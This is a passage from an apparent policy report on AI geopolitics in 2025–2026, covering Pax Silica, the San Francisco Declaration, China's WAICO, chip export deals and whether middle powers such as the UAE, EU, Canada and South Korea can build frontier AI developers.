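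Between the two, Leicht described a strategy of building spheres of influence. The government still allows sales, but it cares less about revenue than about the conditions it attaches to each export approval, which tie the buyer to it and close the buyer's market to its rival. Middle powers get access on exclusive terms and provide natural resources or manufacturing capacity in return. Leicht saw the AI Diffusion Rule as an American attempt at this strategy and China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme as a precedent. The Gulf deals, which the United States had only begun to negotiate when he wrote, come close to his description, with the Gulf states providing capital and energy.

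The strategy works only while other countries will make political concessions for access. Their willingness depends partly on how far the best closed models are ahead of those that anyone can download. Leicht put the lag at roughly half a year in mid-2025, and it does not appear to have vanished in more recent measurements. Their willingness also depends on how scarce American chips remain. Leicht counted Google's and Amazon's own chips among the alternatives to Nvidia's, but those are American too, so only a large supply of Chinese chips would seriously weaken Washington's leverage.

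Leicht, who did not predict two sealed camps, thought the hardest case for middle powers was a mismatch in which the United States guards its frontier AI while China, unable to close the gap, gives models away and undercuts American prices. A country would then have to choose between paying more to be at the frontier and paying less to be behind it, and could later find that it had chosen wrongly. That is a fair description of late 2026, except that Washington has also been approving chip sales to China.

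### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 under Helberg, is the closest thing the United States has to a formal AI alliance. In a talk published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, Helberg described the contest with China as a race for the best technology, for market share and for secure supply chains, and said that opponents were using dependency "as a leash". Minerals are the obvious example. Elcano estimates that China refines almost 90% of the world's rare earths, and notes that China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023.

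Published accounts of Pax Silica's membership differ. ITIF, in *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Elcano also counts the UAE and the Netherlands, but Hudson says Qatar and the UAE joined later, as the eighth and ninth members. By the second summit in June 2026, the members included India, Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union, Argentina, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). ITIF counted 25 members in August. Saudi Arabia is not on The National's list, although the Saudi company Humain has a licence for American chips. Anyone who sees the deals as building rival blocs therefore has to allow for countries getting chips without joining.

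The founding text, which appears in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), is short and imposes no duties. It describes what the signatories "encourage", "believe", "seek" and "understand the importance of". They come closest to a promise in saying that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also "intend" to cooperate more closely on security, including by taking "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The text does not name China or bar members from buying Huawei chips.

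At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement that requires even less. They agreed on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States.

The San Francisco Declaration goes further. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed it on 15 November 2026. According to the fullest account, Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed on two categories to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and know-how whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, telecommunications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them. These definitions are broad enough that they could cover Chinese-run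 port terminals and Huawei phone networks as well as chips.

The ten also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies and proposed five working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of AI across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. However, each government still decides what to restrict, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the Declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

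| Text | Date | Signatories | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica Declaration** | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Shared aims on supply chains; an "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology |
| **AI Opportunity Statement** | June 2026 | 35 | A shared vision, with no specific action |
| **San Francisco Declaration** | November 2026 | 10 | Agreed categories of technology and infrastructure to protect; five proposed working groups; stronger enforcement of each country's own rules |

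Fewer governments have signed the more demanding texts, though some of the difference may be temporary. According to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the Declaration within the week. The Dutch signature would matter most, because ASML is the chokepoint that Washington most needs to keep.

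Money is another measure of commitment. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals and manufacturing. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also could not establish these figures for the "Silicon Highway", a cargo-checking system planned for Panama at a cost of up to $50 million.

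The Silicon Highway shows how shared rules could come to favour members. Shippers would attach cryptographic proof to their cargo records, software would score each shipment for risk, and cargo from trusted shippers would clear customs faster. If members' firms could get trusted status and Chinese firms could not, the system would divide trade without a ban. The US proposal does not go that far, and leaves decisions to each country's customs authorities.

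### Three decades of research ties

Scientific research, like compute, might divide into camps. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked for this pattern. They collected about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and another 1.2 million that cite them, and recorded which countries' researchers wrote together and which cited each other.

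Raw counts of joint papers would have misled Gallo and colleagues, because countries with large research systems collaborate widely. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians, but papers with France made up about 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5% of Italy's. To correct for size, Gallo and colleagues generated random networks for each year in which every country kept, on average, its real number of collaborations and partners. They measured how many standard deviations the actual tie between two countries was from the random average, and treated a tie as significant if it was more than two above. They did the same for citations, then grouped pairs of countries whose scores changed in similar ways from 2000 to 2021.

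Gallo and colleagues found that the United States and China had drifted apart on both measures. The two countries' joint papers increased, but much more slowly than their output would predict. Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, most of them neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam. Among the other large producers, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel, which the researchers call bridges, drew closer to both. They conclude that AI research is polarising into two spheres of influence, with the bridges connecting them for now. Two other ways of generating the random networks gave the same results.

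The study supports the bloc view in one respect. The AI papers it covers end in 2021, before the first American controls on advanced chips, so the chip deals did not cause the pull towards two poles.

The membership of the two spheres is a problem for the bloc view. Gallo and colleagues describe trends for seven of the nine countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, and only Britain had moved towards the United States alone. India, Singapore and South Korea had moved the other way, Japan and Israel had moved towards both, and Australia falls in different groups in two of the study's analyses. These trends show the direction of change rather than the strength of ties, and India still had significant ties with American researchers. Even so, research ties before 2022 would have been a poor guide to which countries joined Washington's group in 2026. Either chips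 and security matter more to governments than past research collaboration, or some of these governments are keeping ties with both sides.

### What China offers

Chips are the weakest part of China's offer. Chinese companies appear to run few AI data centres in other countries. Leicht thought in 2025 that China was too far behind in compute and models to attach conditions to its exports, as Washington does.

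China's models are a stronger offer, because many of them are open-weight and cheap to run. Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) reported in August that an Alibaba model had become the most downloaded in the world. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) argues that Chinese models can change the balance without beating OpenAI's or Anthropic's, as long as they are useful, available and widely adopted. Wong and colleagues add that Chinese firms lead in using AI in factories and logistics, which is what many governments in South-East Asia want it for.

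Open weights are a poor tool for building a bloc, however. A government that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing does, so China gains influence and good will but little power to punish. A ministry could also run Kimi K3.1 Pro on Nvidia servers in an American-operated data centre without belonging to either camp.

Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to an August 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. If it imposed them, Beijing could grant or refuse access to those models, as Washington already does with American chips.

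China also has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty, Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. President Xi Jinping launched it at a conference there in July. In November the Chinese legislature's standing committee ratified the agreement, and the Foreign Ministry spoke of 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about the ministry's briefing. WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica, which is not based on a treaty. Its stated work is practical cooperation and training for poorer countries, and the ministry has invited every country to join.

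Chinese officials and newspapers have attacked the San Francisco Declaration on the same grounds. The day after the signing, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed circles. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* added that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the signatories' own companies lose markets. An earlier article in the state-run Global Times, Qi and Yin's *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (2026), described the American demand for loyalty as an obstacle to multipolarity.

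The economic argument has some force. The rest would be more convincing if China had not used its own near-monopolies over critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war of 2025. Elcano expects dependence on Chinese refining to last at least another decade. Until it ends, each side can hurt the other, which gives both a reason to avoid complete separation.

### Vague commitments and members that hedge

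Critics doubt that Pax Silica amounts to a bloc. Christopher Cytera of the Center for European Policy Analysis complained of unclear membership criteria and vague commitments. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany are important in chipmaking but were not among the first signatories, though the Netherlands and Germany have since joined. Jeffrey Bean defends the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but concedes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

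The lack of binding commitments matters less than it seems. Washington's power comes from its licences, which it can grant or refuse whatever the Declaration contains, and the Western cold-war embargo on technology also ran without a treaty. Four days after the signing in San Francisco, the new remote-access controls took effect worldwide without needing any member's approval. Some allies have also already accepted real costs. Elcano describes how ASML stopped selling its advanced lithography machines to China and how South Korean firms, under direct American pressure, limited memory sales and the upgrading of their Chinese plants. These restrictions predate Pax Silica and are the best evidence that a common policy is possible.

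Elcano divides Washington's partners into allies, who help build the technology and would have priority in a crisis, and clients, who may buy it on American terms. It also expects the United States to prevent a new ASML or TSMC from appearing outside American control. Such a group could exclude China and still have only one independent developer.

A more serious difficulty is that the United States does not follow the rule it recommends. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee, while asking partners to coordinate their own controls. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy analyst, described this to CEPA as "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." Elcano interprets it as a doctrine, which it calls the "moving gap". Under this doctrine, Washington lets China buy a generation of chips once a better one is ready, and the revenue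 helps pay for the generation after that. The policy aims to keep China six to 18 months behind, which requires keeping the chip trade between the camps partly open.

Some countries want ties with both powers. Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica and WAICO. Its president told the Shanghai conference that "no country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence," according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, which explains that Kazakhstan needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

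Washington has become less patient with this. Wong and colleagues recall that in January 2026 Helberg dismissed a "purity test" for members, saying the United States would soon run out of friends. By August, Reuters had seen a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, the department wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter.

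At that time Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of in both groups, which counts in favour of the bloc view. India, Qatar and the UAE had all signed with Washington and, as far as was known, not with Beijing. Some countries hedge in other ways. Saudi Arabia, which is outside the American group, is one of the few countries with both American and Chinese data centre operators. Leicht describes India as trying to keep somewhat friendly relations with China alongside close economic ties to the United States. Neither the founding text nor the San Francisco Declaration rules out such relations with China.

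South-East Asia has gone furthest in refusing to choose a side. Of the eleven members of the regional association ASEAN, only Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica. Malaysia's former trade minister said that the country's neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei, according to Wong and colleagues. Indonesia, which has not joined, expects a 360-megawatt campus on the island of Batam, operated by an Australian company, to run 170,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027. The November controls may complicate that plan, because they exempt only American companies.

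Even governments that have joined may find it hard to stay. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports mass demonstrations in the Philippines against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. The political analyst Ian Bremmer calls the initiative good and overdue but questions the demand that governments choose sides (*US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?*, GZERO Media, 2026). He asks why a government would bet on President Trump's policies when it knows they may not last.

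### Evidence that would show a real bloc

A government gives up little by signing a declaration. Better evidence of a bloc would be a member that gave something up for the group, or one that was punished for refusing. Kazakhstan is the obvious test, because in late October it still belonged to both Washington's group and WAICO. If Washington expelled it, or delayed its licences until it left WAICO, other governments would know that the two memberships were incompatible.

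Another sign could come if the working groups produced a common list of restricted goods and India or the UAE enforced it against its own companies. The Declaration would then have changed behaviour that licences alone do not affect. Further Dutch or South Korean restrictions would be weaker evidence, since those governments were cooperating before Pax Silica existed.

American chip sales to China weigh against the view that the deals build rival blocs. If the chips Washington has already approved were delivered in large numbers, that would be hard to reconcile with a closed bloc. China's conduct matters as much. Its side would start to look like a bloc if it kept its best models or refined minerals for WAICO members, or asked them to refuse American equipment. So far it has not asked for loyalty or exclusivity, at least in public.

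Models may be the best test of whether rival blocs are forming, because they cross borders most easily. A chip embargo can succeed even as Chinese models spread through Japanese offices and Indian start-ups, which would divide hardware into blocs but not software. Frontier development could still split in two without forcing the countries that use AI to do the same. A member government that banned Chinese models from its whole economy, and not just from its ministries, would take on a burden that no text yet requires.

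## The view that the deals spread frontier AI to middle powers

A government that runs a Chinese model on American chips still relies on developers in two countries. Supporters of a multipolar landscape think this can change, because the United States is selling its partners the hardware a new developer needs. Many governments want this change. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that countries should not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats this phrase as the core of his AI policy.

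*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that middle powers can succeed. It argues that a partnership of mid-sized economies "can feasibly produce frontier AI models", but that each of them acting alone probably faces "insurmountable barriers". The Gulf states are a partial exception because they have so much capital. A multipolar landscape could therefore emerge if a rich state used the chips it buys to build up its own developer, or if several states pooled their resources.

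### How chips could produce a developer

The Gulf route starts with money and energy. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost about $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. The cost of serving a model grows with the number of users, but training it costs a country of ten million people as much as a country of 300 million. Most small countries can't afford to try, but the UAE can, since the 2028 cluster would cost about 1.5% of its $1.4 trillion pledge to the United States.

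That money could buy a lot of compute if Washington allowed it. In October 2025, according to the same memo, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. G42's share of the draft UAE framework was equivalent to at least a million H100s.

Chips should then attract researchers, who want to work where they can run large experiments. MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, opened its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025 with a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Its president, Eric Xing, said the laboratory gave the university access to "a talent pool that understands how to scale research into real-world applications" (AAP's *MBZUAI Launches Institute of Foundation Models and Establishes Silicon Valley AI Lab*). The prospect of chips in Abu Dhabi was evidently not enough to bring all of these people to the Gulf.

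Abecassis and colleagues are more hopeful about talent. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that governments could "call home" many of them. However, the figure includes people who were born in Toronto or Paris and have spent their careers in San Francisco, and it doesn't measure how many would accept an invitation to return.

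American tenants also pay for data centres that a national company could not fill by itself, and the company's engineers learn to run large clusters. The company can then train its own models.

In the last step, the supplier comes to need the partner. If an American company keeps much of its computing capacity in Abu Dhabi, a quarrel between the two governments puts the company's services at risk. The partner can use this to bargain for looser conditions. The UAE's exemption of July 2026 shows that such bargaining can work, although Washington justified it by the UAE's help in a war, not its data centres.

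The argument is weakest where it moves from hosting chips to training frontier models. A country can earn income from renting out chips without developing any models, and it cannot use those chips for its own training runs. A Gulf government that wants a frontier developer has to give up some of that income for years, with no guarantee that the model will be good.

### Why importing may not be enough

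Buying American models or downloading Chinese ones would be cheaper. The best argument against relying on imports is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against foreign use of Anthropic's best models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Anton Leicht (2026) concluded in *The Moonshot* that U.S. allies were so powerless that they could lose frontier AI "as mere collateral damage of domestic U.S. policy".

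Open-weight models avoid that danger, since no one can switch off a downloaded copy. Abecassis and colleagues reply that developers may stop releasing new ones. They argue that once open models can help with serious attacks, security agencies in the United States and China will press developers not to release them, and countries that relied on downloads will fall further behind. Beijing's reported interest in limiting foreign access to its best models makes this more plausible than it was when they wrote.

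In *Import Imperatives*, however, Leicht warned middle powers against building their own models at all costs, which he thought would waste time and money on a winner-takes-all business with low margins. He preferred a mix of smaller domestic models and import deals with several suppliers. Both essays assume that a government needs a guaranteed supply of frontier AI, but they differ on whether it has to make the best models itself.

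### What the candidates have built

Abu Dhabi has the strongest record in the Gulf in developing AI models. In January 2026 G42, the American chip company Cerebras and MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters (MBZUAI (2026)). On 3 September MBZUAI's institute released K2 Horizon, a set of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The university calls them the largest fully open models in history, where "fully open" means that it promised to release the training data and code as well as the weights (MBZUAI). A day later the German writer Patrick Cornelißen found that the licence was clean but that the training data had not yet appeared (Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*).

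The largest K2 Horizon model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but the two models' scores are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index between the two results.

K2 Horizon is weak evidence that the American deals create developers. The first known delivery under the new UAE framework came in May 2026, four months before K2 Horizon's launch, so much of the work probably predates those chips. The institute's staff work in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. A second Emirati laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, released three models in October, including a version of its Falcon model for Emirati Arabic, according to the newspaper Al Bayan (2026). These models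 serve a language that the leading companies neglect, which is useful but a different goal from reaching the frontier.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain launched a chat service in August 2025 that runs on ALLaM, an Arabic model with 34 billion parameters. Since then its largest announcements have been about chips and data centres.

The largest model from any of the candidates is Large 4, which has one trillion parameters. Mistral, a Paris company, released its weights in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. Kimi K3.1 Pro is almost three times as large, though size is a poor guide to quality. Mistral also grew without a chips-for-capital deal. Brookings describes Mistral's growing dependence on Nvidia's hardware, on Microsoft as a financier and customer, and on selling computing capacity, and doubts that a lone European champion can keep up.

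Canada's candidate is Cohere, a Toronto company that sells models only to businesses and governments. Its Command A model, from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters. Cohere is also taking over Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known AI developer. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) presents the deal as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The Canadian government calls Cohere one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world, which is generous, since no company from a middle power ranks among the leaders.

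South Korea has the broadest programme. Its government supports several domestic consortia and makes them compete. SK Telecom, one of the competitors, announced A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, in December 2025. Epoch AI considers 59 American models from 2025 notable, along with 35 Chinese and eight South Korean ones, according to a science ministry count cited by Brookings. Epoch added four Korean models from the first half of 2026. Notable models aren't necessarily at the frontier, and Brookings says the Korean ones don't match the best American and Chinese systems.

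India's programme covers both chips and models, and subsidises compute for domestic developers such as Sarvam, which announced a 105-billion-parameter model in February 2026. An expert interviewed for DQ India's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* thought India's plan was ambitious but underfunded, and recommended a shared "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries fund together.

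Japan is starting later and with a different focus. Noetra, a company with 44 corporate and institutional investors, is developing models for robots and factories. It expects to have a model that handles several kinds of data around fiscal year 2028 and one for robotics around 2030.

### Plans to pool resources

At Davos, Carney argued that "collective investments in resilience are cheaper than everyone building their own fortress" (quoted in Yunusov's *Sovereignty Is Not Solitude*). Canada has since tried to organise such investments. In February 2026 it launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany to share AI models, computing infrastructure and research. Its national strategy, published in June, calls for a "coalition of aligned democracies" that would pool talent, compute and public purchasing (Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The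 strategy also lists AI partnerships with the UAE and Qatar, which are not democracies.

On 29 October Carney announced that Canada would buy a stake in Cohere for up to C$1.6 billion, alongside Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz. In return Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure there by 2030 (Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026)). The next day Canada joined EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing network, so Canadian researchers and companies can apply for time on Germany's JUPITER supercomputer. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called this "compute power no one can build alone" (McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

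The European Union has the largest plan. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running models. The EU and national governments would contribute up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion.

Gulf money is also moving into other middle powers. France and the UAE announced a one-gigawatt AI campus in France in February 2025, with an estimated investment of €30 billion to €50 billion. That May, the Emirati fund MGX, the French public investment bank, Mistral and Nvidia agreed to build a campus near Paris that would open in 2028. Qatar's Qai and the investment firm Brookfield are developing a data centre on the estate of the Drax power station in northern England (The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026)). These projects give Gulf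 investors a share in computing capacity outside both the Gulf and the United States, and the campus near Paris also links MGX to a model developer, Mistral. They are the best reason to think that the Gulf route and pooling could be combined.

AI laboratories and cloud providers in several countries already pool compute on a small scale to offer the public Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland. Taylor and Tan (2025), in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, see the project as a start on an AI equivalent of Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. But partners can share the work of serving a finished model much more easily than the work of training a new one, because each can run its own copy.

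### Chatham House's four options

The London think tank Chatham House lists four strategies in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026), and only one involves building a large shared model.

| Option | What the country does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialise** | Becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, with ASML | A foreign buyer may acquire the company, as Google did with Britain's DeepMind in 2014 |
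| **Align** | Commits to the American or Chinese system in return for guaranteed access | The UAE | Little room to manoeuvre if the larger power changes course |
| **Share** | Pools money, infrastructure and bargaining power with similar states | The European Union | Members must trust one another and keep to common rules |
| **Hedge** | Combines several foreign suppliers with selected domestic capacity | Japan | Needs expert staff and may arouse suspicion on all sides |

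Chatham House classes the UAE, often the first example in arguments for a multipolar world, as a case of alignment. In this account, Abu Dhabi gave up hope of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American technology. It negotiated well because it had capital and energy to offer, and became "a valued partner, not a vassal state." Chatham House still calls alignment a bet that one superpower will remain willing and able to provide access.

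These options overlap in practice. Japan hedges among suppliers while specialising in robotics, and the UAE trains its own open models, K2 Horizon and Falcon, while aligned with the United States. Chatham House recommends that aligned states keep enough technical skill to leave if the terms deteriorate, and maintaining that skill may be the most sensible purpose for the UAE's models.

None of the four options is meant to produce an independent developer. Chatham House thinks complete technological independence is out of reach for most countries and says the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader". Siyi Liu of Cambridge, in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), also recommends small coalitions built on complementary strengths and regards AI independence as unattainable. Brookings wants middle powers to concentrate on AI for hospitals, power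 grids and other critical systems, where buyers care about who controls the supplier. Much of the writing in favour of middle powers is therefore about how they can gain leverage while AI remains concentrated, and does not predict a multipolar landscape.

Katja Bego of Chatham House argues that rising defence budgets and fear of dependence could start a shift to a multipolar AI market (Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*). Armies have a reason to pay for a domestic model even when a foreign one is better, which would give national developers steady customers. But a market can have many suppliers of military or industrial AI while only two countries build the most capable general models.

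### Announced money and built capacity

Most of the plans to build new capacity are still plans.

| Project | Announced | Position in late 2026 | Who would train a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU gigafactories** | Up to seven, about €30 billion | Bidding; first sites expected around mid-2028 | No single developer |
| **EuroHPC, with Canada** | Shared access to European supercomputers | JUPITER is running, with about 24,000 AI chips | Whoever wins time on it |
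| **Canadian public compute** | 500 megawatts of data centres; a C$890 million supercomputer | Not built; no host chosen for the supercomputer | No single developer |
| **Cohere** | Up to C$1.6 billion from Ottawa | Company operating; Ottawa will pay in stages | Cohere |
| **Noetra** | Cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips | Planned | Noetra |
| **Paris campus** | Venture of MGX, Mistral, Nvidia and a French state bank | Planned opening in 2028 | Possibly Mistral |

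The European plan is now smaller and later than expected. Abecassis and colleagues assumed in their memo that Europe would have five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, enough for a serious attempt at the frontier. Brookings notes that the EU first spoke of €20 billion for the programme, twice the public money now on offer, and that the first sites will open about a year later than the memo assumed. The full €30 billion is about 5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expect to spend on capital projects in 2026.

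Dividing the money among sites makes the comparison worse. Seven equal gigafactories would cost about €4.3 billion ($5 billion) each. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading cluster in 2028 will cost four times as much as each of these. The EU could concentrate its money on one or two sites, or link several, but governments that contribute will want something built at home.

Canada has a similar gap. The 500 megawatts it pledged in November would power about 250,000 chips, by Mohammed Soliman's estimate of chips per gigawatt, which is a sizeable number. But the pledge is partly meant to help smaller start-ups that larger companies are crowding out of the market for compute (Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*). Dividing the chips among many start-ups may be good industrial policy, but it leaves fewer for a single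 large training run. Meanwhile, Meta has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta.

Abecassis and colleagues anticipated the objection about money, arguing that middle powers need not match American spending because DeepSeek and Mistral had come fairly close to the frontier with much less, and a partnership could bet on methods that depend less on scale. That remains possible, but the bet would have to work repeatedly, because richer rivals can adopt a cheaper method as soon as they learn of it.

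### A common owner and purpose

Airbus is the favourite precedent for pooling. According to Brookings, it worked because it was a company with its own balance sheet and responsibility for delivering aircraft, and because airlines placed binding orders before the first planes flew. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European project to connect national cloud and data services. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product. After years of work, it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

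Judged this way, most of the middle powers' plans resemble Gaia-X. EuroHPC shares machines among researchers with unrelated projects. The Canadian–German alliance covers research, standards, infrastructure and procurement, but no government has made it responsible for a model. EU member states compete over where to put the gigafactories and whose companies will use them.

Cohere's takeover of Aleph Alpha is much closer to Airbus. It would create one company with customers on both sides of the Atlantic, a state among its shareholders and a product to sell. The difficulty is its small size. Ottawa's C$1.6 billion, a little over US$1.1 billion, is roughly the projected cost of one leading training run in 2026, and the company also has to pay for salaries, experiments and data centres.

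Governments could help more as customers than as investors. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money for the gigafactories. Brookings proposes that European, Japanese and South Korean governments commit a fixed share of some purchases to one another's suppliers. A developer could borrow against such contracts, as Airbus could against its orders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that a "third stack" of technology, independent of the United States and China, is viable only if middle powers agree on common standards for what they buy. In June the Commission proposed a law that would let public buyers of cloud and AI services consider more than price, but Brookings doubts that it would change many decisions.

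### Independence on American chips

Almost every project in the table needs Nvidia's chips, so whether its backers could become independent developers depends on how easily the US government could withhold those chips. That varies by partner.

G42 is in the weakest position, because its exemption expires in April 2027. If it sold a majority stake to American companies to keep its access, it might become a successful developer in Abu Dhabi without making the UAE an independent one. If the United States refused further access, chips already in the country would keep running, and anyone who had downloaded Abu Dhabi's models could still use them. But the refusal would stop the next generation, which Abu Dhabi would need to stay at the frontier.

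Japan, Canada and the main European countries are better placed, because as close allies they can normally buy AI chips without a licence, but Washington can change this policy. Brookings expects that a serious middle-power coalition would provoke threats to change it, and notes that Noetra's cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction. Canada's choice of partners shows that it is far from breaking with the United States. Nvidia is investing in Cohere beside the Canadian state. Carney has said that his talks with the United States are not adversarial, and has cited his government's access to Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of American companies' continuing role (The Star's *Wary of Americans, Canada bets on its own AI* (2026)). BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that he agreed at the G7 summit in June that the United States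 could lead a coalition on AI.

A coalition that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have an advantage that no Gulf state has, because these countries supply lithography machines, chip materials and high-bandwidth memory that American companies cannot easily replace. If they acted together, Washington would risk losing those supplies by refusing them chips. Brookings advises them not to use the supplies as a threat, and so far ASML and the South Korean memory makers have mostly gone along with American restrictions. Still, the ability to retaliate would bring a coalition much closer to independence than money and electricity alone could.

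Washington may try to prevent such a group from forming. The immediate target of the draft State Department letter against "duplicative initiatives" was China's WAICO, but Brookings points out that the letter never names China and could equally cover a coalition of middle powers. If officials sent it and enforced it that broadly, Japan and South Korea might have to choose between Pax Silica and a joint project of their own.

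## The view that the frontier stays in the United States and China

Analysts who expect frontier AI to stay concentrated base their case on the fact that the leading companies are growing faster than their challengers, so a coalition of middle powers could keep its chips and still fall behind. They expect the compute deals to change who hosts AI and who pays for it, while frontier models keep coming from American companies and, some way behind them, Chinese ones.

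### Compute shares by country

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, so customs records show where most of them go. Using these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the release. China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of its chips are weaker models. All other countries, including Canada, Japan and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18% or so of the compute.

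An older estimate gives a similar American share. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, used public sources to compile a dataset of 500 systems. They found that the United States had about 75% of the systems' combined computing performance in March 2025 and China had 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so China's apparent fall from 15% to 10% in the newer estimate may come from the change of method.

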